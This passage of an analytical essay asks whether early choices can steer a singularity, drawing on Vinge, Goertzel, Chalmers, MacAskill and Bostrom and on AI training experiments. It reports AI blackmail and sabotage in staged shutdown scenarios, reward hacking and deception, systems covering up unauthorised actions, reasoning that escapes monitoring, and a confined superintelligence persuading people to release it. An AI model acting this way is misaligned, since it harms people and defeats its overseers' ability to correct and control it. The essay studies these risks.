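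| Happiness and growth, meaning more patterns of greater complexity | Humanity would probably disappear, since people are far from maximally happy |
| Happiness, growth and choice | People could refuse to change, but gains elsewhere might outweigh their refusal |
| Choice first, with happiness and growth to settle conflicts | Every mind might choose to play video games alone for ever |
| Preservation of humanity | People would have to stay human even if all of them wanted to become something else |

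Goertzel prefers the combination of happiness, growth and choice but doesn't specify how much weight each should get, and the weights could determine whether humanity survives. Suppose that a world with humanity scores 50 for happiness, 50 for growth and 90 for choice, while a world that has replaced humanity scores 90, 90 and 20. With equal weights, the world without humanity scores higher, by 200 to 190. If choice counts double, the world with humanity scores higher, by 280 to 220.

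Yudkowsky instead proposed the standard of "humaneness", which is roughly what people wish they were. For example, most people might wish to be more compassionate and less tribal. Goertzel objected that most people also consider belief in God a good part of human nature, while he considers it harmful. Asking what wiser people would wish does not help, because we would first need a standard of wisdom.

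Goertzel concedes that reason alone cannot choose between first principles. He looks for "universal attractors", patterns that tend to appear in many different complex systems. Moderate compassion may be one, since members of a small tribe are more likely to survive if they look after one another. But parasitism has also evolved many times, which is no reason to admire it. Preferring a principle because it tends to arise comes close to assuming that whatever is likely to happen is good.

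Vinge's 1993 essay questions all such standards. He thought the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds with only slow communication between them. If a mind can copy itself a thousand times, anyone who counts choices must decide whether the copies get a thousand votes or one, and anyone who adds up happiness must decide whether a thousand identical pleasures are better than one. If a criminal's mind merges with an innocent one, it is unclear whom to punish. But people alive today do have separate minds, so killing them would be wrong by ordinary standards, however strange the minds that came afterwards.

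### Whether greater intelligence brings greater kindness

People could leave these questions to superintelligent machines if such machines were certain to be good. Yudkowsky was once sure they would be. In the 2001 revision of his *Principles*, he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligent machine would be super-ethical, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness and love.

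Chalmers attributes to Immanuel Kant the view that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If that is right and intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion". David Hume held that a being could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but is not certain.

Kant's view leads to a safe outcome only if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, rationality includes morality, the machine acts on its conclusions, and the right conclusions favour human beings. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. The last condition is easy to overlook. A perfectly moral superintelligence might replace humanity if that really were best from a neutral standpoint. Yudkowsky accepted this in the *Principles*, where he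 wrote that superintelligences might be right to break people up into spare atoms.

In an opinion piece for Arab News, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh argues from experience that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest, and suggests that a far greater intelligence might find cruelty and domination self-defeating. But he adds that he is not using "intelligence" in its usual sense. If he includes kindness in the word's meaning, his claim is true by definition and gives no reason to expect kindness from a machine that excels at chemistry and programming. Domination is also most likely to be self-defeating among equals, who can retaliate. As Transpolitica points out, people who find an ant colony on a building site destroy it without much thought.

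Rafizadeh's better argument is that people evolved amid scarcity and tribal conflict, and a machine need not inherit their urge to dominate, but by the same reasoning it need not inherit their sympathy. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to build something like "maternal instincts" into AI so that it values people as a mother values her child, which would be unnecessary if such instincts came with intelligence.

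I. J. Good suggested a reason for machines to be kind that does not depend on instinct. In Vinge's paraphrase, they should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Each generation of machines in an intelligence explosion can expect to have superiors soon, so it might want this rule to hold. But its kindness to people would not make its successors follow the rule, and Vinge admitted that the payoff from following it was hard to spell out.

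Transpolitica notes that even if a perfect intelligence would be perfectly kind, the machines that companies build may have defects. A company in a hurry might also disable a machine's ability to refuse a harmful order because it wrongly considers that safety feature unnecessary.

The orthogonality thesis, which holds that ability and aims can vary independently, is the usual reply to the hope that capable machines will automatically be kind. For example, a chess program searches for moves that lead to positions with high scores. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search looks just as thoroughly for moves that lead to defeat. Caplan (2016), an economist answering a challenge from Yudkowsky, agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge. A machine can also do harm without hatred. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine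 whose only goal is to make paperclips uses people's atoms as raw material.

The orthogonality thesis implies that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, not that one is likely. In a chess program, the code that searches for moves is separate from the code that scores positions. Chalmers finds it far from obvious that every AI system, or even the human mind, separates reasoning from values in this way. A system that learns its abilities and aims from the same training might come to share its makers' values, or its aims might resemble those values only in the situations it was trained on. Only experiments on actual systems can show which is more common.

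### How much survival is worth

A future in which everyone survives might still be much worse than the best one possible. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this case in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in 2025. He treats the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does, measured as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve.

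Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the future would then be only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise the expected value to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80%, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

The essays defend low figures like 10% by arguing that a single serious moral mistake could destroy most of a future's value. A society might end poverty and disease but mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital minds, much as prosperous past societies kept slaves and thought themselves decent. Several partial failures could have the same effect if a future's value is the product of several factors. With five factors, a society that got each half right would achieve 1/32, or about 3%, of the best possible value.

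If the five factors added up instead, the same society would achieve 50%. Someone who thinks a free, healthy and prosperous world is most of what anyone could want might say 90%. With survival still at 80%, making survival certain would then add 18 points, while perfecting the future would add only eight. In MacAskill's model, improving the future can add more than improving the odds of survival whenever the future's percentage is lower than the chance of survival. But estimating that percentage requires choosing a standard first. For example, Goertzel's world of people who play video games alone forever would score highly if judged by choice but badly if judged by growth.

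## Whether choices made beforehand can shape what follows

People who agree on what a good singularity would look like may still be unable to bring one about. Goertzel sets out three possibilities for a Transcension, his word for a fundamental change in life and mind. In the first, the world could end up in many different states, and present choices affect which one it reaches. In the second, mind and reality settle into the same basic state whatever anyone does now. In the third, humanity enters a domain that many other minds already occupy, and how it arrived makes no significant difference.

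People can steer towards some kinds of Transcension and away from others only if there are many possible end states. If the end state is the same whatever people do, or if others have already settled it, people can only choose whether to go there. In that case, they should work towards a Transcension if the world after it would be better than the world without it, and avoid one otherwise. Goertzel wrote that he had no idea how likely each case was.

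These cases describe only where the process ends. Two routes to the same end could be very different for the people who live through them, for example if one included a war. Someone who cares mostly about the next hundred years could therefore have good reason to prefer one route, even if every route reached the same place after a million years.

### What steering needs

Suppose a foundation funds research today to make a good outcome more likely. The money steers the outcome only if four conditions hold.

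- The outcome responds to early action. If every path leads to the same state, the research makes no difference in the end.
- The effect lasts. A stone thrown into a river changes the current, but only for a second or two.
- Someone can tell which direction is better. The choice of a lottery ticket can change a person's life for good, but nobody can pick the winning ticket on purpose.
- Someone is able to act. An astronomer who sees an asteroid coming cannot deflect it without a rocket.

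MacAskill gives a similar list in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays. Path dependence is the lasting influence of early conditions on where a process ends up. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the far future to be. He requires effects to last this long because he is concerned with the whole of the future, so someone concerned with the coming century can count shorter-lived effects too.

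Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) addresses the remaining condition, that someone can act. It says the case for trying to improve the future ultimately depends on how compelling the available actions are, and it concedes that its own proposals are only potential actions that nobody has examined deeply.

### Avalanches and watersheds

Vinge thought that people could not prevent the singularity but could affect it, because they would start it and were free to set its initial conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, since even the largest one starts with something small. He added that, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

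Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer route in "intelligence amplification", which means using computers to extend human minds instead of building separate artificial ones. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of a person and a computer, and networks that would make a group more effective than its members. By the end he was sure only that such projects deserved consideration and might give people more options. He also found the route a little scary. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that because people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. Chalmers, by contrast, would build systems based on human brains first if possible, because he expects them to keep basic human values, whose faults people at least understand.

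How much people gain by trying to steer depends on how often they pick the right direction. Suppose a nudge raises the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points if it goes the right way and lowers it by ten if it goes the wrong way. People who pick the right direction nine times out of ten gain eight points on average. If they are right six times out of ten, they gain two. If they are right only half the time, they gain nothing on average, so they are influencing the outcome without steering it.

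The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described such situations in an 1873 essay, which Transpolitica quotes. At what he called "singular points", influences too small for anyone to take into account can have enormous results, as when a spark burns down a forest or a spore blights a potato crop. On a watershed between two valleys, an imperceptible deviation determines which valley a traveller descends into, and prediction becomes impossible.

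Transpolitica concludes that people need to act before the singularity passes beyond human control, but this does not follow solely from the outcome being sensitive to small changes. If imperceptible deviations decide the outcome, a research project is one more deviation among millions, and its sponsors cannot know which outcome it will lead to. But a hiker on a watershed who can see both valleys can easily choose between them, because a deliberate step is much larger than the effect of a gust of wind. A sensitive moment is a good time to act if people can see roughly where the paths lead and can influence the outcome more than the accidents that would otherwise decide it.

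### Whether anyone can see the valleys

On the horizon view of the singularity, nobody can foresee what comes after it, so nobody can aim at a particular outcome. Transpolitica accepts much of this, and includes the practical impossibility of foreseeing the outcome in its definition of the singularity. But it argues that broad features may be predictable even when details are not. For example, if a terrorist connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on random radioactive decay, the explosion is sure to be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen. Anguished argument on social media is also predictable, but what legislators will then do is not.

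The example shows that uncertainty is no reason for calm. It is weaker evidence that anyone can steer a singularity, because people have exploded nuclear bombs and know what they do, but have no such experience with superintelligence. People can also know that an event will be enormous without knowing how to make it better.

A chess spectator who cannot predict a single move by a strong program can still predict that it will beat a beginner, because the spectator knows that the program is trying to win and plays well. Similarly, someone who knew a superintelligent system's aims could forecast the broad result without knowing how the system would bring it about.

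Such a forecast is only as good as the description of the aims. The rules of chess define winning exactly, but no such rules exist for human welfare. Chalmers gives the example of a system built to ensure that human values are fulfilled, which might do this by changing the values. Its makers would have correctly predicted that it would succeed, but badly misjudged what success would involve.

### Whether early effects wash out

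Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, argued in November 2026 that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen, and that people can probably do little to affect how it turns out. In his view, slowing AI progress would delay the explosion by only a few years. He also argued that alignment research, the effort to make an AI system's aims match what people intend, could not keep up with AI progress during the explosion, and that the superintelligent AI would do that research itself and decide on its own alignment.

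But an AI that decides on its own alignment can only start from the values it already has. If people gave it those values, they have affected the decision. Smith's conclusion therefore holds only if starting values make no lasting difference or people cannot set them reliably. The evidence on whether people can set them reliably is mixed. Smith also allows that alignment research might catch up if progress is steady, so his pessimism applies mainly to a sudden explosion.

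MacAskill argues against people who think that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over long periods. Many of them make an exception for human extinction, which is permanent. He points out that an AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks that preventing this would improve the far future is therefore judging one civilisation to be better than another, and cannot dismiss all such comparisons as hopeless. The argument works only against people who already make the exception. Someone who doubts that we can compare an AI civilisation with a human one can accept the argument and remain a sceptic.

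Hardly any state or doctrine has lasted, which seems to favour the sceptics. MacAskill replies that advanced technology could remove the causes of past upheavals. Rulers died, and they could not fix the values of the next generation or build institutions that stayed loyal to their goals. New inventions, rebellions and foreign rivals also upset their plans. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that nothing can last, but it doesn't show that anyone can steer the outcome, because the person who throws the ball cannot choose the slot.

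His most detailed mechanism, which he takes from *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is a constitution that AI enforces. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) A dominant government could fix its constitution in place like this:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution.
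3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that newer systems still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A ruler could also persist through a close imitation of himself. If Stalin had been able to train one, copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army.

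Even a weak initial hold on power might become permanent. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it succeeds depends on how the risk of failure changes from one term to the next. If every term has a 10% chance of failure, the government has only a 35% chance of lasting ten terms, or 10,230 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with every term, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

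These mechanisms make lasting influence plausible, but mostly for whoever holds power at the time. MacAskill expects that anyone who becomes a global dictator is unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. The procedure also begins by giving an AGI exactly the goal its makers want, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance (a measure of spread) in the possible values of the future. Most of that third would come from things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a judgement, not a calculation. Even on his view, this century would settle a large part of how good the future is, but probably not most of it.

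### The values of early systems

Most hopes of steering a singularity rest on the values of the first systems, and Chalmers describes how those values might carry over to later ones. If people value scientific progress, for example, they can build AI that values it too. That AI will naturally build successors with the same value, and so on up to superintelligence, whose values may largely determine what happens in the world. Chalmers calls limits on a system's values "internal constraints" because they concern how the system itself works.

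How people can set an AI system's values depends on how they build it. If they program it to follow decision theory, they can specify its utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes. If the system learns, they control only where it starts, how it learns and what they reward. If it evolves, it may end up with values that favour its own reproduction, and Chalmers sees little reason to expect such a system to defer to people.

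Even if the first system has good values, the last might not. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which an AI can save the world only by building a powerful successor at once, with no time to get the successor's values right. An AI that tries to preserve its values may also make mistakes, and even a successor that is merely indifferent to people could be disastrous for them.

A simple model shows when the first system's values matter. Suppose each system in a chain has either good or bad values and designs the next. A good system has some chance of producing a bad successor, and a bad system has some chance of producing a good one, perhaps because people notice the fault and correct it. The table gives the chance of good values after 49 generations, which is how many it would take for intelligence to rise a hundredfold if each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last.

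| Chance of losing good values, per generation | Chance of regaining them, per generation | Good at the end, if the first system is good | Good at the end, if the first system is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 69% | 31% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

In the top row the first system matters a lot, because nobody ever corrects a mistake. In the bottom two rows it makes almost no difference, as in Goertzel's case of a single end state. But those two rows have very different results, so people could still steer by making mistakes rarer or corrections more common. Whether it is worth more to get the first system right or to keep later systems correctable depends on the rates of mistakes and corrections, which nobody has measured.

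Some researchers want a mathematical proof that an AI system and all its successors will keep benign values. Chalmers thinks it is optimistic to expect people to reach AI this way. He would instead make sure, as far as possible, that the first AI more intelligent than humans shares human values, and he hopes it would then work out how to pass them on to its successors. He also suggests giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people have time to study each generation before allowing the next.

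If Kant was right that reason favours some values over others, a sufficiently intelligent system could reject its makers' values as irrational. All such systems might then arrive at the same values, regardless of which they started with. People would have less control, though the resulting values might be better than their own. Chalmers cites Robin Hanson's view that it is more important for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values, but he objects that a system much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws.

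Confinement could not replace good values for long. Vinge compares a confined superintelligence to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Chalmers agrees that a superintelligence would escape a virtual world if it wanted to leave and could communicate with people, for instance by working out what would persuade them to release it. He still recommends building early systems in virtual worlds, where developers can observe them before giving them any power. Confinement helps developers find out what a system values, but it cannot control what happens after the system gets out.

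### What training experiments have found

AI developers now write down the values they want their systems to have. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and conduct that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. The document acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the text. Several Claude models contributed to the document, so existing systems already have a small part in shaping their successors.

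Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained models on documents that discussed how a model should behave, before the usual training by example. Models given identical examples could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen earlier. This is a small-scale example of path dependence, limited to the training of a single model.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, asked whether good conduct carries over to situations unlike those in training. They used staged scenarios in which a model acts on its own and has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one, the model learns from emails that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of scenario, after different kinds of extra training.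 (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

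The last row matters most for steering. The model was trained on conversations in which it advises a user facing a dilemma, but in the test it faces the dilemma itself and can act. The training still carried over, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and that model also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Most of the benefit came from one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

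Training on near copies of the test helped much less in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not focus on blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents survived a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This is encouraging evidence that an early influence can last, but the test covered one further stage of training, not dozens of generations of redesign.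 The researchers say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Seven months later, a colleague was gloomier. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the most obvious method in the earlier experiments also had only narrow effects. But Anthropic had applied its improved methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so Lindsey's remark suggests that these methods have not solved the problem. By the time of Lindsey's update, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow.

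Lindsey also reports that it may be getting harder to follow a model's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If these methods fall short, developers may be unable to tell whether their changes to a system's values are improvements.

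Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training from human feedback, thinks current methods push models' values in the wrong direction. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If this is typical, the later stages of training could undo good values instilled earlier. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and hopes they will do better, so he evidently thinks their choices matter.

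Others have grown more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for optimism is that models absorb a good deal about human values from vast amounts of human writing before anyone tries to teach them those values. Another is that developers release many models in succession and can learn from their mistakes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right.

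Learning from mistakes corresponds to the earlier table's column for the chance of regaining good values. Garriga-Alonso's argument assumes that progress is smooth and that no new model gains a decisive advantage. In the sudden explosion Smith describes, developers would have little time to correct mistakes, so the values of the last system they had trained themselves would matter much more.

### Handing decisions to AI

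If people built a superintelligence with good values, they could let it make the important decisions. In late 2026 this idea became the subject of a public dispute under the name "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI and let it direct the future of the species. The writer Ruxandra Teslo had encountered this attitude among people who build AI. In Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large laboratory says he would not choose rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but sees no other option once superintelligence exists and thinks it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even such optimistic visions leave people little room to determine their own future.

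Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. The figure is hard to interpret because supporting a handover could mean anything from preferring it to any other future to accepting it as better than extinction.

Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that executives at other companies were criticising a view they associated with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and said his essays had consistently called for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. He distinguished letting AI run the world from letting it do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also said that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier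 models without meaningful human supervision. That arrangement would give Claude control over the chain of successors through which early values are supposed to last.

Williams does not believe the denial, and thinks Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest the opposite. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes an objection that applies even if Amodei is sincere. A democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, and nobody has voted on that. Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, but the company decided what to do with their suggestions. The public has only a small share in steering if it can adjust a system's values but cannot refuse the system.

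Deliberately handing control to an AI system could be a very powerful way to steer the future, since the choice of system would affect almost everything that followed, possibly for as long as the system lasted. But the people making the choice would have to judge the system's values correctly the first time. Suppose they are 95% sure that the values are good. If they give up control for good, they accept a 5% risk of permanent rule by a bad system. If they can take control back, and would notice bad values in time in half of the bad cases, the risk falls to 2.5%. However, people who keep control may use it badly.

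How much people could still steer events afterwards depends on what the AI controls. In 2004 Goertzel saw two strong options. "AI Big Brother" would be a dictator with stability as a main goal, which would keep the peace and prevent anyone from building dangerous technology. "AI Buddha" would start from Goertzel's principle of happiness, growth and choice and would repeatedly rewrite itself. The first designers' choice would bind everyone who came later under Big Brother, but it might eventually stop having an effect under Buddha. He tentatively preferred Buddha, but wanted much more research on simpler systems first.

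An AI that only enforced rules would leave more decisions to people. MacAskill's constitution could be very complex, so it could include a procedure for amending it. People would then hand over enforcement but could still change the rules, as long as the AI kept accepting their amendments. MacAskill also notes that two countries could have AI enforce a treaty between them for a limited time.

A handover may also happen without anyone choosing it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's views and not necessarily the company's, imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people assisted by AI. Human managers would only slow such a firm down, so competition would give them a strong incentive to take their "hands off the wheel". If this happened across the world economy, people would lose control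 of commerce and, increasingly, political power. They might still live well if the machines held them in high regard, but no one would have selected the machines for that. *The Silent Consensus* warns that people could make wise decisions at every step and still end up with an outcome they did not want.

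## Changing the pace and the order of technologies

Even if people cannot choose a superintelligence's values, they may be able to change when it arrives and what other technologies exist by then. This could help even if Bostrom's completion conjecture is right that people will eventually develop every important technology they can, because the conjecture does not determine when or in what order they do so.

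Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used the name "differential technological development" for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He argued that an imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough, because a little cheating does only a little damage, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could kill everyone. He therefore wanted defences to arrive first, for example vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before new biological weapons.

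The risk in such cases depends on how long the weapon exists before the defence does. Suppose that a weapon arrives in 2040 and the defence against it in 2050, and that each year in between carries a 3% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 26%. Bringing the defence forward by eight years cuts it to 6%, while delaying both by ten years leaves it at 26%.

Bostrom thought superintelligence should come early because people would have to face its dangers eventually, and it could help them with other dangers, for instance by quickly developing defences against nanotechnology. Advanced nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless people wanted to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

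The best order depends on how much people would learn by waiting. As an invented example, suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. Humanity would have an 80% chance of surviving both if superintelligence came first, and 72% if nanotechnology did. But if nanotechnology came first, and ten more years of research cut the risk from superintelligence to 7%, the chance would be 84%.

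### Making people more intelligent first

Vinge's proposal to amplify human intelligence with computers is an early example of changing the order. More capable people might be better able to handle a superhuman machine when it arrives. Vinge also expected this route to be easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

His list of projects ranged from software to brain surgery. He wanted decision-support programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it, and displays that let people use their intuition to direct a computer's search through a hard mathematical problem. A direct link to the brain could help stroke patients even if it carried only 100 bits a second. For links that carry much more data, he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop while connected to simulated nerve tissue.

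Vinge feared a "sinister elite", but he also worried about what an amplified mind would become. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have for the person it once was after it had grown great enough. An amplified person might then outgrow the human values that make amplification attractive.

It is also hard to speed up intelligence amplification without speeding up AI. Vinge expected advances in one to be useful in the other. For example, a program that helps an AI researcher think better also brings the next AI system closer.

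In the mailing-list post *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave other reasons for rejecting a proposal to reach superintelligence by gradually enhancing people. He argued that each round of neurological enhancement would take at least a decade, because it would have to start in infancy to have a real effect, and that he could not rely on the world surviving that long. He trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs. He also expected that the first enhanced people would simply build AIs, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one.

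He has since changed his mind about this too. According to a footnote in a 2026 paper by Bostrom, he and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help the world through the eventual transition. The enhancement would still take decades, but the ban they want would provide that time if it held.

### The argument for haste

In the same 1998 post, Yudkowsky argued against delaying the singularity, even if people could: "Sooner or later, some generation will face the choice between Singularity and extinction." He thought the world was too unstable to stay as it was and could settle into only two lasting states, one in which a nuclear or nanotechnological war had killed everyone and one that followed a singularity.

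Even if some generation must make this choice, it need not be the present one, because a later generation might have better odds. Yudkowsky did not expect the odds to improve, because he thought that starting conditions would have little effect on what happened inside a singularity, and that trying to control one could leave the Earth "scoured bare". If preparation is useless, waiting only allows more time for a war to break out. He later came to believe that an AI's starting goals matter enormously, which removes the main support for his argument.

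A world that had learned to prevent both major wars and superintelligence might be a third lasting state. To survive for a very long time, it would need a very low yearly risk of failure, as the earlier arithmetic on bans shows.

### A model of delay

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes between state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, and step risk, which comes with making a particular transition. A climber on a ledge beneath falling rocks faces a state risk while staying there and a step risk when jumping to safer ground. Waiting makes sense if the climber can use the time to fix a rope, but it also increases the chance of being hit by a rock.

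*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies this distinction to superintelligence. Let *s* be the yearly background risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as war or engineered disease. Let *T* be the number of years that people wait before building a superintelligence, and *p*(*T*) the risk that it then causes a catastrophe. If success ends the background risk, then

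chance of survival = (1 − *s*)^*T* × (1 − *p*(*T*)).

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that *p* starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The table shows the chance of survival for two levels of background risk.

| Delay | *s* = 0.2% a year | *s* = 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 years | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| 5 years | 87.3% | 79.7% |
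| 10 years | 91.2% | 76.0% |
| 22 years | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| 50 years | 90.4% | 36.4% |

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. At *s* = 0.2%, this holds for about 22 years, until the transition risk has fallen to 1.9%. At *s* = 2%, it holds for only about two years, when the transition risk is still 16%. That delay raises the overall chance of a safe transition by only half a percentage point.

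In the safer world, launching at once lowers the chance of survival by nearly 14 percentage points compared with the best delay. In the more dangerous world, a 22-year delay lowers it by almost 18 points. Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely would do best to wait seven or eight years, which would give them a survival chance of about 84%.

Binder notes that countries and companies may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that expects a nuclear attack faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole, so it would accept a more dangerous machine. Sharing a safety technique could then backfire if it made the machine safe enough for that government to accept but still too dangerous for everyone else.

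### What breaks the model

Delay helps only if people learn something while they wait. If *p* stayed at 20%, a 22-year delay at *s* = 0.2% would lower the chance of survival from 80% to about 77%. The next table shows how the best delay changes with the speed of safety progress, with *p* still starting at 20%.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Best delay at *s* = 0.2% | Best delay at *s* = 2% |
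|---|---|---|
| Half | 6 years | 3 years |
| A tenth | 22½ years | 2 years |
| 3% | 39 years | none |
| 1% | 18 years | none |
| Nothing | none | none |

The longest delays make sense when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If it moves quickly, the work is soon finished, and if it barely moves, waiting achieves little. Knowing that safety research is slow is therefore not enough to decide whether to wait longer or stop waiting.

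A delay can also let a less careful developer launch first. Suppose a careful developer is three years ahead of a rival whose machine would carry a 40% risk. At *s* = 0.2%, the chance of survival is 80% if the careful developer launches at once and about 85% if it waits almost three years. If it waits slightly too long and the rival launches first, the chance drops to about 60%. With a lead of only six months, it could safely gain at most about one percentage point.

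The model also treats superintelligence as a single event, although companies release many systems in succession, and it assumes that success removes every other danger. It counts all survival as equally good, so the value of a delay in the model doesn't depend on whether the delay leads to a better future or whether a tyrant enforces it.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026) uses a similar model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and arrives at much shorter delays. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average, instead of about 40.

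Someone who wants only to maximise the expected length of existing people's lives, and must choose between building superintelligence now and never building it, would do better to build it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. Here *x* is the risk that it kills everyone, 1,400 is the average number of years people would have left if it succeeded, and 40 is the average without it. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to about 33%.

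Bostrom then allows for waiting. With the same 20% starting risk, falling by a tenth a year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. This is shorter than 22 years mainly because he counts every ordinary death as background risk, at 2.5% a year, and not just catastrophes that would end humanity. With a 2.5% background risk, the simpler model gives a delay of about four months.

His answer also depends on how people value the distant future. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best delay grows from eight months to a little over two and a half years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to zero.

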